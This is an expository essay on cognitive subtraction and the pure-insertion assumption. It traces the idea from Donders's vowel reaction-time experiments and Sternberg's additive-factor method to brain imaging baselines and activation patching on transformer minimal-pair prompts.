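# Cognitive subtraction and the assumption of pure insertion, from reaction times to transformer prompts

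## What a task subtraction assumes

Cognitive subtraction is a method for isolating a mental process that researchers can't observe on its own. A researcher measures something, such as people's response times or the blood flow in their brains, under two conditions that should differ in only one process. The researcher then subtracts one result from the other and attributes the difference to that process. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced the method in the 1860s to time mental acts. Brain imaging researchers adopted it in the 1980s, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now make similar comparisons.

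A task contrast compares measurements from two conditions, and the control condition that the researcher subtracts is the baseline. Cognitive subtraction is an inference from these measurements, and it can be wrong even when both are perfect. It relies on an assumption called pure insertion. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) define this as the assumption that an extra process neither changes the existing processes nor elicits new ones. Price and Friston (1997) state only the first part, that the added component has no effect on the processes that the baseline task also engages. This difference affects what an experiment can test.

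Suppose a woman cycles to work in 20 minutes, or 28 when she buys bread on the way. She concludes that buying bread takes 8 minutes. The ride without the stop is her baseline, and pure insertion is the assumption that buying bread doesn't change the rest of the ride.

Genon and colleagues describe a laboratory version from memory research. Recognising a pair of words that one has studied together draws on recollection and a sense of familiarity, while recognising a recombined pair draws on familiarity alone. Subtracting the second condition from the first should leave recollection. Much of the work in designing such experiments is matching the two conditions. Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, use the example of a contrast between looking at faces and looking at houses. The pictures should have the same brightness,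 contrast and colours, and thirty different faces should be matched with thirty different houses, since five houses would provide less variety. Such matching removes differences between the stimuli, but it cannot guarantee that the processing common to both conditions runs the same way in each.

### Three ways to get the wrong 8 minutes

The bag of bread may swing from the handlebars, making the woman pedal more slowly the rest of the way. If that adds 2 minutes to her ride, buying the bread took only 6. She pedals on both rides, but the errand has changed how she does it. In an experiment, the most likely cause of such a change is attention. Genon and colleagues point out that a task often demands more attention than its control condition, and that researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the extra attention from effects specific to the task. A participant who is trying harder may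 also process the same word or picture more thoroughly.

Alternatively, the errand may add another process. She has to lock the bicycle outside the bakery, which takes a minute and isn't part of the plain ride. Whether that minute counts as an error depends on what she wanted to know, since someone interested in how much time a stop adds would include it. With mental processes, a theory of the task has to determine what to include. A person who must read a word and also judge it may hold the instructions in mind, or check the answer before pressing the button. Theories disagree about whether these processes are part of judging or something extra.

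The error can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose that on ordinary days she spends 3 minutes buying coffee at a kiosk, and on bread days she gets her coffee at the bakery instead. The subtraction still gives 8 minutes, but the bakery stop took 11, because the baseline trip included a kiosk stop that the bread-day trip left out.

The use of rest as a baseline is a notorious case of this in brain imaging. As Jones and colleagues observe, people told to rest think about their shopping, a recent argument or the discomfort of the equipment, and the experimenter controls none of it. In *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, Voets, Ashtari and colleagues (2025) discuss scans that help surgeons avoid language areas. They note that memory consolidation and inner language continue even in rest periods of 3 seconds. Subtracting rest from a language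 task can therefore remove some of the activity the surgeon needs to see. When a judgement about tones replaced rest as the baseline, the same word-meaning task produced a visibly different brain map. They advise planning in terms of task contrasts, never tasks alone, because the location and extent of the activation depend as much on the control condition as on the language task.

In *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, Price, Moore and Friston (1997) distinguish the difficulty of finding a good baseline from the effect an added component has on existing ones. For the baseline problem they recommend conjunction, which uses at least two pairs of tasks that differ by the same component and looks for the difference common to all the pairs. The effect on existing components needs a different design, and a little algebra shows why.

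### Four measurements instead of two

Let Y be whatever the experiment measures, and let A and B be two factors that a task can include or leave out. A might be reading a word and B saying a word aloud. There are then four possible conditions: Y(0) with neither factor, Y(A) and Y(B) with one each, and Y(AB) with both. A researcher who wants to isolate B by subtraction measures two of them and computes

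Y(AB) − Y(A).

If B has the same effect whether or not A is present, the two factors are additive. If the effect differs, they interact, and the size of the interaction is a difference of differences:

I = [Y(AB) − Y(A)] − [Y(B) − Y(0)].

Take these invented results, in arbitrary units:

| | B absent | B present | What B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | Y(0) = 10 | Y(B) = 11 | 1 |
| **A present** | Y(A) = 14 | Y(AB) = 22 | 8 |

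The subtraction yields 22 − 14 = 8, and the researcher credits 8 units to B. Without A, however, B adds only 1. The interaction is 8 − 1 = 7. Rearranging the formula shows where those units went:

Y(AB) − Y(A) = [Y(B) − Y(0)] + I, or 8 = 1 + 7.

This is what Price and colleagues mean when they warn that the difference between two tasks includes the interaction term.

A single subtraction cannot reveal the problem because the numbers 14 and 22 are compatible with any interaction. If Y(B) had been 18, B would have added 8 in both rows and the interaction would be zero. If it had been 25, the interaction would be −7. A researcher who ran only two conditions cannot tell these cases apart, and testing more people would only narrow the uncertainty around the 8. The remedy is a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors. Friston, Price and colleagues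 (1996) urged brain imaging researchers to use it for this reason in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*.

A adds 4 units on its own and 11 when B is present, so the difference is again 7. The 7 units therefore belong to the combination, and we can't tell from the table whether B changed the processing that A requires or A changed the processing that B requires.

An interaction of zero doesn't prove pure insertion either. Suppose B always triggers a further process that adds c units, just as stopping at any shop means locking the bicycle. Then c appears in both brackets of the formula and cancels, so the interaction is zero even though the subtraction attributes c to B. The same happens if B displaces some activity that goes on equally with and without A. A factorial experiment is therefore a reasonable test of Price and Friston's version of the assumption, which concerns the effect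 on shared processes, but it can miss violations of the second half of Genon and colleagues' version.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale of measurement. Readings of 10, 20, 20 and 40 give a raw interaction of 10, but B doubles the reading with or without A, so the interaction vanishes on a logarithmic scale. An interaction therefore counts against pure insertion only if there is reason to think that separate processes would add up on the scale used. In the table above, taking logarithms would not remove the interaction, because B multiplies the reading by 1.1 without A and by about 1.57 with it.

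Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, write out the additive model behind brain-imaging subtractions. In simplified notation, the neural activity N in one small region during a task is

N = b₀X₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

Each X from X₁ onwards stands for a mental process, each b for the amount of activity that supports it in that region, and b₀X₀ for activity that supports no mental process in particular. In the simple linear version, the b's are constants and no term stands for two processes acting together. Leaving out such a term expresses the assumption of pure insertion. Shulman and Rothman also point out that b₀X₀ is generally about ten times as large as the increments that tasks produce, so a 5 per cent fall in it during a task would cancel half of a typical increment. They go further than most critics and propose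 relating total brain activity directly to behaviour, without assuming separable mental processes. A researcher can accept their arithmetic without adopting this proposal, because a factorial design already removes the need to assume that processes do not interact.

### Engaging the whole and watching a part

The assumption matters beyond psychology because researchers also use task contrasts to find out how mechanisms work. The philosopher Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, describes a common strategy called a top-down experiment, in which the researcher engages a system in some activity and looks for changes in one of its parts. For example, in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky put rats in a maze and recorded from neurons in the hippocampus. Certain cells fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular spot while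 facing a particular way. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, class brain scanning during cognitive tasks as the same kind of experiment. The change in the part is evidence about its role only if the task manipulation switches on the activity of interest and nothing else that would affect the part. Suppose the 8 units in the table came from a brain region. "This region performs B" would be a poor reading, because B alone changes the region's activity by only 1 unit. The region might combine the products of A and B, or perform A more intensively when B is also required.

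Craver himself had a related worry about the maze result, that hippocampal firing and navigation might both be effects of a common cause. He therefore wanted researchers to pair top-down experiments with bottom-up ones, in which they disable or stimulate the part and watch the behaviour of the whole. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich add that the activity the researcher induces in the part must be of the same kind as the activity the task produces, and in an overlapping range. In their roundworm example, brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a touch neuron fire faster. Overstimulating that neuron can kill it, but no amount of brushing will, so it would be a mistake to join the two findings into one causal story. A contaminated task contrast can lead to the same mistake, because it gives the researcher the wrong level of activity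 to match.

### Blood, oxygen and activations

The imaging experiments use two kinds of scanner, and neither detects the firing of neurons directly. In positron emission tomography (PET), the participant receives a radioactive tracer, such as water containing oxygen-15, and the scanner maps where the blood carries it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no tracer and measures the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which rises when the blood contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin. Active tissue uses more oxygen, but the percentage increase in blood flow is usually two to four times as large, so the local blood becomes richer in oxygen. The response peaks about 5 seconds after the neural activity begins. The BOLD signal is a less dependable guide to neural activity than users of fMRI once hoped. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can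 oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic, a memory task and control conditions. In about 40 per cent of the image points with significant BOLD changes, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. A later imaging study, *Task-evoked deactivations*, found that glucose use rose during a task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed level or fell. An interaction in an fMRI experiment could therefore arise partly in the blood supply.

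A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Its components are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the numbers at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given text. The model then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how much more probable the model makes one token than the other. Researchers can record every activation exactly, and can also replace a component's output with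 its output on another text, a technique called activation patching. Even with exact recordings, they cannot assume that effects are additive. Components add their outputs to a running total at each position, but later components respond to that total nonlinearly, so two changes together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

In this work, the two conditions of a contrast are often two prompts, the texts given to the model, that form a minimal pair. The term comes from linguistics, where pairs such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in one sound and in meaning, show that English treats *p* and *b* as distinct units. Linguists extended the idea to sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", where one small change decides whether the sentence is grammatical. For a transformer, a minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one feature, and the altered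 one is called the counterfactual prompt. The rest of the two prompts can match word for word, which is a closer match than any two mental tasks can have, but matching the texts doesn't guarantee pure insertion, which is an assumption about how the model processes them.

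## Donders's vowel experiments, 1865 to 1868

In 1850 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz timed the signal that travels along a frog's nerve. He stimulated the nerve close to the muscle and then farther away, and measured how long the muscle took to contract each time. Dividing the extra length of nerve by the extra time gave a speed of about 100 feet per second. He could not remove the nerve from a human being, so he applied a weak shock to the skin at one of two places, such as the big toe or the base of the spine, and the person responded as fast as possible with a hand movement. Helmholtz subtracted the shorter time from the longer and attributed the difference to the extra stretch of sensory nerve, which gave a speed of about 200 feet, or 60 metres, per second.

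Donders raised two objections to Helmholtz's subtraction in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868). It is hard to give two patches of skin equally strong shocks, and the strength of a shock affects how fast people react. More seriously, the subtraction is valid only if the brain's part in the reaction takes equally long wherever the shock lands. Donders thought this unlikely from the start. Similarly, someone who enters a room by one of two doors, with a different errand for each door, is unlikely to take exactly the same time to leave by a third. Helmholtz had counted any difference in the brain's time as travel time in the nerve.

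Other researchers who repeated the experiment got very different speeds, often about half of Helmholtz's, and Donders was not surprised. He preferred a newer experiment that did not involve the brain. Helmholtz's student Nicolai Baxt stimulated the motor nerve of the thumb muscles at the wrist and above the elbow, with the arm fixed in plaster, and obtained 33 metres per second. But the brain was probably not the only source of these differences. Helmholtz and Baxt later measured about 64 metres per second in midsummer and found that the nerves of a warm limb conduct faster.

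Donders wanted to measure the time taken by mental processes, which Helmholtz had assumed to be constant. A person takes about a fifth of a second to answer a flash of light with a hand movement. Donders divided such a reaction into twelve steps, from the effect on the sense organ to the contraction of the muscle, but he could give a rough duration only for conduction in the nerves. That left less than a tenth of a second for forming an idea and making a decision, and the data did not rule out that these took no time at all. So he inserted further mental work into the task and measured how much longer the reaction became. He reasoned that the added time would be the duration of the inserted act.

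Donders had criticised Helmholtz's assumption that the brain takes equally long to process signals from the toe and the spine, but his own method needed a similar one. He had to assume pure insertion, which here means that the original twelve steps take the same time with or without the extra act.

Donders ran his first experiment with his student Johan Jacob de Jaager and reported it in 1865. Participants wore electrodes on both feet and answered a shock with the hand on the same side. They took 66 milliseconds (ms) longer on average when they didn't know which foot would receive the shock. Donders allowed for the left hand being 9 ms slower than the right, but his only comment on the premise of pure insertion was that the whole process was otherwise the same in both cases.

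### Calling and answering

The 66 ms covered two acts, recognising which foot had received the shock and choosing the hand. To separate them, Donders used speech. Two people sat at the mouth of a phonautograph, an instrument that traces sound vibrations on a turning cylinder. One called out a vowel, usually with a consonant in front of it, and the other repeated it as quickly as possible. A tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second drew a wavy line on the same cylinder, so Donders could count the vibrations between the start of the call and the start of the answer.

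He used three tasks:

- In the *a* task, the participant knows which syllable is coming, for example *ki*, and repeats it.
- In the *b* task, any of five syllables may come, and the participant repeats whichever it is.
- In the *c* task, any of the five may come, but the participant answers only *ki* and otherwise stays silent.

Psychologists now call *a* the simple task, *b* the choice task and *c* the go/no-go task. Donders pointed out that in the *c* task the participant can hold the mouth ready to say *ki*, as in the *a* task, and only has to breathe out when they recognise it. He concluded that *c* adds recognition to *a*, while *b* adds both recognition and a choice of response.

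One August evening, a man named Hamer called out the sounds and Donders answered. They mixed the three tasks on each roll of paper so that tiredness would affect all three equally, and obtained 38 timed answers.

| | Mean (ms) | Shortest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: known syllable | 201 | 170.5 |
| *b*: repeat any syllable | 284 | 237.5 |
| *c*: answer only *ki* | 237 | 212.6 |
| *c* − *a*: recognition | 36 | 42 |
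| *b* − *c*: choice | 47 | 25 |

Donders averaged the two columns, which gave (36 + 42)/2 = 39 ms for recognition. The *b* task took longer than the *a* task by 83 ms on the means and 67 ms on the shortest times, an average of 75 ms. Subtracting the time for recognition left 75 − 39 = 36 ms for the choice. Donders wrote that choosing took slightly less time than recognising.

However, choosing takes 11 ms longer than recognising according to the means, and 17 ms less according to the shortest times. Donders valued the shortest times because any distraction lengthens a reaction, and he thought the quickest answers showed the process undisturbed. But he also warned that getting near the true minimum takes a long series of trials. Each shortest time here comes from a single utterance, so the 42 ms is the difference between two individual utterances of *ki*.

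Donders expected mean times to give larger differences than the shortest times, because a disturbance should slow a complicated task more than a simple one. If so, distraction and the inserted act interact, and the measured duration of the act depends on how attentive the participant is. For recognition, however, the means gave a smaller difference than the shortest times.

The means are not very steady either. The three rolls of paper give recognition times of 16, 42 and 45 ms. On the one roll that Donders printed in full, the *c* task produced four answers. He could not strengthen the result with other people's data, because many of them spoke when they should have kept silent. He sensibly rejected a whole series if this happened even once, because someone who answers the wrong vowel has probably not waited to recognise the right one. The well-known figure of 39 ms therefore comes from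 one man's responses on one evening.

### Skin, colour, print and speech

Donders had also compared *a* and *b* tasks with other stimuli. These are the mean times that recognition and choice added together:

| The participant had to distinguish | and answer by | Added time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| a shock to the left or right foot | moving the hand on that side | 66 |
| red or white light | moving the right or left hand | 154 |
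| two written vowels | saying the vowel | 166 |
| five written vowels | saying the vowel | 170 |
| two spoken vowels | repeating the vowel | 56 |
| five spoken vowels | repeating the vowel | 83 |

The figure for colours is an average over five people, whose times ranged from 122 to 184 ms. Donders, who was twice as old as the others, was the slowest. His 184 ms for two colours was more than three times his time for two spoken vowels.

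Such variation doesn't refute pure insertion. Recognising a colour may take longer than recognising a vowel, in which case Donders had inserted a longer process. He, however, supposed that people tell two colours apart as quickly as two sounds, and he attributed the difference to the response. Everyone has practised repeating sounds, whereas answering red with the right hand was a convention of his laboratory. He believed that with enough practice, people would respond to colours as quickly as to sounds. He explained the quick answers to shocks in a similar way, since people already tend to answer with the hand on the side where they feel something. When he asked for the opposite hand, they took longer and often mixed up the hands, although the shocks and the movements were the same as before.

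This explanation is plausible, but it means that the time needed to decide between two possibilities varies with how natural the response is to the stimulus and how much practice the person has had. It also means that people must be equally practiced at the tasks whose times the researcher subtracts. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, treats this as the major problem with Donders's version of the method. People become experts at almost any task they repeat, and the difference between an expert's time on one task and a novice's time on another doesn't measure anything specific. According to the same chapter, some later studies found shorter average times in the choice task than in the go/no-go task, which would make the duration of the choice negative.

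Donders was more puzzled by written vowels, for which the added time was about double that for spoken ones. He had as much practice reading vowels aloud as repeating them, and his simple reactions to light and sound took almost the same time, 195.3 and 195.2 ms. He decided that the extra time must be spent on recognition. A letter's image falls on different parts of the retina depending on the letter's size and where the person is looking, while a spoken vowel has characteristic overtones that stay nearly the same whatever the pitch of the voice.

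Donders could check this with the *c* task, which was supposed to measure recognition alone. When he tried it with written vowels, recognition took hardly longer than it had with spoken ones. He gave no figure, but if recognition took about 40 ms, the subtraction would leave about 130 ms for choosing to say a written vowel, compared with 36 ms for a spoken one, even though the participant chooses among the same five sounds in both cases.

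Donders rejected that conclusion and proposed that recognition itself had worked differently in the two tasks. In the *b* task he had to avoid expecting any particular letter, so that he was equally ready for all of them. In the *c* task he could keep one letter in mind and check whether the letter he saw matched it. Earlier experiments on stereoscopic vision had convinced him that having a shape in mind beforehand greatly helps people to recognise it.

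He was probably right, and if he was, the method fails here. Recognition is then quicker in the *c* task than in the *b* task, so *b* − *c* includes that difference as well as the time taken to choose. The problem can't be limited to print, since Donders also described himself as ready to recognise one particular sound when he did the *c* task with spoken vowels. The mouth is already in position for *ki* in the *a* and *c* tasks but can't be in the *b* task, so *b* − *c* also includes the time it takes to shape the mouth. One may want to count that as part of choosing, but it isn't a purely mental act.

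Donders answered one possible objection to *c* − *a*, that it measures only how much longer it takes to identify a vowel than to hear one. He replied that people in the *a* task do not wait until they hear the vowel. They are so tense that someone waiting for a light will respond to a bang, a knock or an electric shock. He therefore thought that *c* − *a* covers the whole interval from the first awareness of something to the complete idea of the sound, which is what he meant by recognition. His reply also describes people in the *a* task as ready to respond to anything, which people in the *c* task must avoid.

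### Cattell, Külpe and Ach

James McKeen Cattell, an American at the psychological laboratory in Leipzig, doubted that the *c* task added only recognition. In *The Time Taken Up by Cerebral Operations* (1886), he argued that the participant still has to decide whether to move after recognising the stimulus. The difference between *c* and *a* therefore includes an act of will as well as a perception, and he did not think it possible to add one without the other. Wilhelm Wundt, who ran the laboratory, had tried to add only the perception by telling people to respond to every stimulus, but only after distinguishing it. Cattell couldn't follow this instruction. He either moved at the same moment as he recognised the stimulus or waited and then had to decide to move.

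In Cattell's simplest version of the *c* task, a white surface appeared on half the trials and nothing on the other half. Two observers, B and C, took 211 and 241 ms to respond to the white surface, compared with about 150 ms in a simple reaction. Cattell put the excess at 61 and 95 ms and divided it equally between perception and will. He had no evidence for an equal division, and argued only that the error could not be great because the times were so short. The error could still be large relative to those times. The same halving would reduce Donders's recognition time from 39 ms to about 20.

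A better idea was to stay within the *c* task and change only what the observer had to recognise. If the act of will takes equally long each time, differences between the results reflect perception. After subtracting the simple reaction and his estimate for the will, Cattell obtained these perception times:

| Recognising | B (ms) | C (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| a picture of a common object | 96 | 117 |
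| one of ten colours | 105 | 117 |
| a capital letter | 119 | 116 |
| a short English word | 132 | 141 |

His estimate affects the absolute values but not the differences between the rows. Both observers needed only slightly longer for a word than for a letter, so Cattell concluded that people see a word as a whole. These comparisons still assume that participants take no longer to act on a word than on a letter. But participants do the same kind of thing in every row, so the comparisons don't require removing a process from the task. Sternberg's memory-search experiments used the same advantage some eighty years later.

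Cattell also distrusted other laboratories' numbers. He found that telling a red light from a blue one took 75 and 109 ms, for perception and will together, where Johannes von Kries and Felix Auerbach had reported 12 and 34 ms. He noticed that one model series in their appendix used 22 reactions and another only 9, and inferred that they had ignored more than half of the reactions in the second. He wrote that with averages made in this way "any results desired can be obtained". His own comparison also had a flaw, because he set these values beside Donders's 184 ms, which came from a task that used two hands and so included a choice between them.

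In 1893 Oswald Külpe attacked the premise in general, arguing that the subtraction is valid only if the preparation, the effect of the stimulus and the movement are all identical in the two tasks. He held that the preparation never is, because someone who knows exactly what is coming can prepare better than someone who knows only the range of possibilities. Having to recognise the stimulus seemed to add 30 to 50 ms to a reaction, but Külpe saw no way to find out how much of this was recognition and how much was poorer preparation. He suspected that it was mostly preparation, because even in a simple reaction, where there is nothing to distinguish, people are slower when they concentrate on the coming stimulus than when they concentrate on their own movement, and that difference was about twice the 30 to 50 ms.

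Donders had used expectation to explain one odd result with written vowels. Külpe saw that it could affect every comparison between a task with a known stimulus and a task with an unknown one. He also mistrusted the *c* task because, with practice, the one stimulus that calls for a movement may come to trigger it automatically, so that the participant no longer needs to identify anything. He thought these tasks were useful for studying what influences a reaction and did not want psychologists to give them up, but he did not believe that they measured the durations of separate mental acts.

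Narziss Ach, who had worked with Külpe, asked participants to describe what they had experienced before and during each reaction. He concluded in 1905 that the instructions create a "determining tendency" before the stimulus arrives, so that the correct movement can follow without a separate act of choosing. If that is right, the *b* task changes the participant's state beforehand instead of inserting a stage of choice after recognition and before movement. But his evidence was introspective, and people may not notice a process that lasts 36 ms.

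### Checking the movement

The idea that a reaction consists of successive stages came back into favour in the late 1960s. Sanders notes in *Reaction Processes* that psychologists realised by then that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis by experiment. An English translation of Donders's paper appeared around the same time, in Koster's *Proceedings of the Donders centenary symposium on reaction time* (1969). In 1985 Gottsdanker and Shragg published a test that supported the hypothesis.

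Other researchers tested pure insertion by looking at the movement. If the tasks differ only in what happens before the movement, the movement itself should be the same in all of them. Ulrich, Mattes and Miller (1999) measured the force of the response in *Donders's assumption of pure insertion*. Another way to check is to record the brain's electrical activity. When a person prepares to move one hand, electrodes on the scalp pick up a difference between the two sides of the head, called the lateralised readiness potential. The time from its onset to the response shows how long the last motor stage takes.

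Miller and Low (2001) measured this lag in simple, go/no-go and choice tasks and found no difference between them, as Donders's method assumes. Danek and Mordkoff (2011), in *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks*, used the same approach and found a shorter lag in the simple task than in the other two. Their result implies that *c* − *a* overestimates recognition time, because it includes some extra motor time. They suggest that the go/no-go task also requires inhibition, to hold back the response until it is clear that one is needed. This extra process would violate pure insertion. But inhibition in the go/no-go task doesn't by itself explain why the lag was also longer in the choice task.

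The two studies are not equally strong evidence about pure insertion. Donders's subtraction is invalid if motor times differ between tasks, but equal motor times are not enough to make it valid, because recognition could still be faster in one task than in another, as Donders supposed it was with written vowels.

There is also evidence against pure insertion in the comparison between the choice and go/no-go tasks, Donders's *b* − *c*. *An ERP study of cognitive architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) compared electrical activity over two motor regions of the brain in these tasks. Over the supplementary motor areas, a component that developed during the reaction in the choice task was absent in the go/no-go task. This is good evidence that choosing between responses adds a process, as Donders believed. But activity over the primary motor cortex and the time from the first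 muscle activity to the completed response also differed between the tasks, so the command to the muscles had changed too.

Berchicci (2023), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of Different Proactive Controls during Response Competition and Inhibition Tasks*, considers the findings on motor time contradictory and suggests that differences in design may be responsible, such as which hand responded and how uncertain participants were about the response. This could reconcile the experiments, but researchers still could not assume that the motor stage stays constant across tasks. They would have to show it for each pair of tasks they compared.

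Cattell's objection also has a mathematical form. In the diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. Berchicci reports that some researchers have fitted such models to data from people deciding whether a string of letters is a word. They conclude that the decision is similar whether participants have two buttons or must either press one button or do nothing. Doing nothing is then one of the two answers, much as Cattell thought. This is compatible with the disappearance of the component in the go/no-go task if keeping still requires a decision but not a selection between two movements.

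## Sternberg's memory-search experiments

The dispute over Donders's tasks was about whether the stages that two tasks share take the same time in both. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method, a way to study stages without adding or removing any. He kept the task the same and varied the difficulty of its different parts. The method's best-known application is to a task called memory search.

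*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) describes an early version of the task. Sternberg showed eight students a list of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After two seconds and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials.

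The mean response time rose almost in a straight line, by 38 ms for each digit added to the list. The fitted line gives 435 ms for one digit and 625 ms for six. Extended to a list of no digits, it gives 397 ms, which Sternberg took to be the time for perceiving the test digit, moving the hand and anything else that doesn't depend on the list's length. In a second experiment, students kept the same list for 180 trials, and the slope was again 38 ms per digit. He concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at 25 to 30 digits per second. That is about four times as fast as people can silently say the names of digits.

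Attributing the extra 38 ms to one more comparison is still a subtraction, but it is easier to check than Donders's. If each added digit slowed every comparison, the line would curve upwards. *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), Sternberg's later account of his methods, therefore treats repeated operations as a special case in which linearity tests the assumptions of subtraction.

Sternberg calculated the largest increase in reaction time that simultaneous, independent comparisons could produce, and the observed increase was larger. But simultaneous comparisons that share a limited capacity can also produce a straight line, because each one slows down when there are more of them, so the straight line doesn't prove that the comparisons happen one at a time.

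### Four factors and four stages

Sternberg also varied the clarity of the test digit, whether the correct answer was yes or no, and how often each answer was correct. He assigned each factor to a different stage:

| Factor | Stage it affects |
|---|---|
| Clear or degraded test digit | Encoding the digit |
| Number of digits in the list | Comparing it with the remembered digits |
| Correct answer yes or no | Deciding between yes and no |
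| How often each answer is correct | Selecting and preparing the movement |

The 1966 data show how Sternberg could separate the effect of list length from the effect of answering yes or no. If people stopped searching as soon as they found a match, a list of *s* digits would require *s* comparisons before a no, but only (*s* + 1)/2 on average before a yes. At 38 ms per comparison, going from two digits to six would add 152 ms to a no and 76 ms to a yes, so the effect of list length would depend on the answer, with an interaction of 76 ms. In the data, the slopes for yes and no differed by only 3 ms per digit over this range, or about 12 ms in all, which was not significant. Sternberg inferred that people search the whole list even after finding a match. The data for a single digit fitted less well, because yes answers were 50 ms faster than no answers. The second experiment did not show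 this exception.

The same reasoning applies to a degraded digit. If people compared its smudged image directly with each remembered digit, every comparison would probably take longer, so the smudges would add more time when the list was longer. If they first turned the image into a clean representation, the smudges would add the same time for any list length. Sternberg's results favoured the second explanation, at least once people had some practice.

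### Why separate stages give additive effects

Suppose a response consists of two stages that take times T₁ and T₂. Factor F affects only the first and factor G only the second, so that

RT(F, G) = T₁(F) + T₂(G).

Let each factor have an easy level, 1, and a hard level, 2. As before, the interaction is a difference of differences:

I = [RT(F₂, G₂) − RT(F₁, G₂)] − [RT(F₂, G₁) − RT(F₁, G₁)].

In each bracket the T₂ terms cancel, leaving T₁(F₂) − T₁(F₁), so the two brackets are equal and I = 0. The result also holds for mean times, even if the two stages' durations are correlated from trial to trial, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

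If both factors affect the first stage, then RT = T₁(F, G) + T₂, and their interaction in RT equals their interaction in T₁, which in general is not zero. Researchers therefore infer that factors with additive effects influence different stages, and that factors that interact influence at least one stage in common.

The derivation does not require pure insertion, because both stages are present in all four conditions. It does assume that the stages follow one another without overlapping, and that each factor affects only its own stage, which Sternberg calls selective influence. Selective influence could fail if a smudged digit left a poorer representation, because the later comparisons would then take longer too.

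Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, adds that changing a factor must not add, remove or replace any operations. Giving the same instructions throughout doesn't guarantee this. For example, many psychologists believe that people recalling a list of words in any order begin with words still in short-term memory, then switch to searching a longer-term store. A smudged digit might likewise need a clean-up process that a clear digit doesn't. If that process always took the same time, the factors' effects on reaction time would still be additive.

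### Comparing tasks or taking one apart

Sternberg calls Donders's approach task comparison and his own process decomposition. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003), he points out that subtraction assumes a theory of each task and a rule for combining the processes, and that its two measurements cannot test the theories or the rule. Process decomposition requires a theory of only one task, and a factorial experiment can test that theory because it can produce an interaction the theory doesn't predict.

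Researchers can test pure insertion by comparing four tasks in a factorial design, as Taylor did for response times in 1966. A series of three tasks, each adding a process to the one before, is not enough. For such a series, Posner and Raichle (1995) suggested checking whether the change in brain activity from the first task to the second plus the change from the second to the third equals the change from the first to the third, but Sternberg points out that this equality holds for any three numbers.

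*Modular processes in mind and brain* also describes a test for Donders's own tasks. If the go/no-go task and the choice task share the stage that identifies the stimulus, making the stimulus harder to identify should add the same number of milliseconds to both reaction times.

Research on sleep loss is Sternberg's main example of a mistaken conclusion from task comparison. Tired people do worse on a wide range of tasks, and in 1991 Dinges and Kribbs inferred that sleepiness has a generalised effect on all cognitive functioning. But every task on which psychologists can measure performance may require some perception, so sleepiness could impair them all by impairing perception alone.

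Andries Sanders and two colleagues had investigated this in 1982 by varying several factors within one task. Sixteen people named the digits 2 to 5, shown as patterns of dots that were sometimes degraded with extra dots. In some blocks of trials they used the normal names, and in others they said "three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5. Each person took part both after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

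The night without sleep slowed responses by 17 ms when the digits were intact and 98 ms when they were degraded, an interaction of 81 ms. But the unfamiliar names slowed responses by about the same amount with or without sleep, and the mean times were within about 1 ms of an additive model's predictions. Sternberg concludes that sleep loss slows the identification of the stimulus but not the selection of a response.

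The interaction is large, and the experiment is a good argument against inferring a general impairment from a list of impaired tasks. But the claim that sleep loss spares response selection rests on one task and one way of making selection harder. *Sleep deprivation affects multiple distinct cognitive processes* (2009) used a diffusion model to separate the components of a judgement about quantity, and its title states a broader conclusion. A later experiment, reported by MDedge, found that up to 51 hours without sleep left working memory essentially unaffected but made other components, such as taking in information, worse. Sleep loss may therefore affect some processes besides perception, but not all of them.

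### Henson's objection

Sternberg calls part of a process a "module" if it can change without changing the other parts. Stages are modules that operate one after another. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a reply to Sternberg's 2011 paper, Henson (2011) accepts that modules can produce additive effects but denies that additive effects on a single measure are strong evidence for more than one module.

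He considers an experiment in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. The number appeared as a numeral or as a word, and its distance from the target varied. The two factors had additive effects on response time, which suggests that one module reads the number and another compares it with the target. But a single module could produce the same result if it responded only to the overall difficulty of the judgement. For example, if a word adds 40 units of difficulty and a close number adds 60, the two together add 100. If response time is proportional to difficulty, the effects on response time are additive too.

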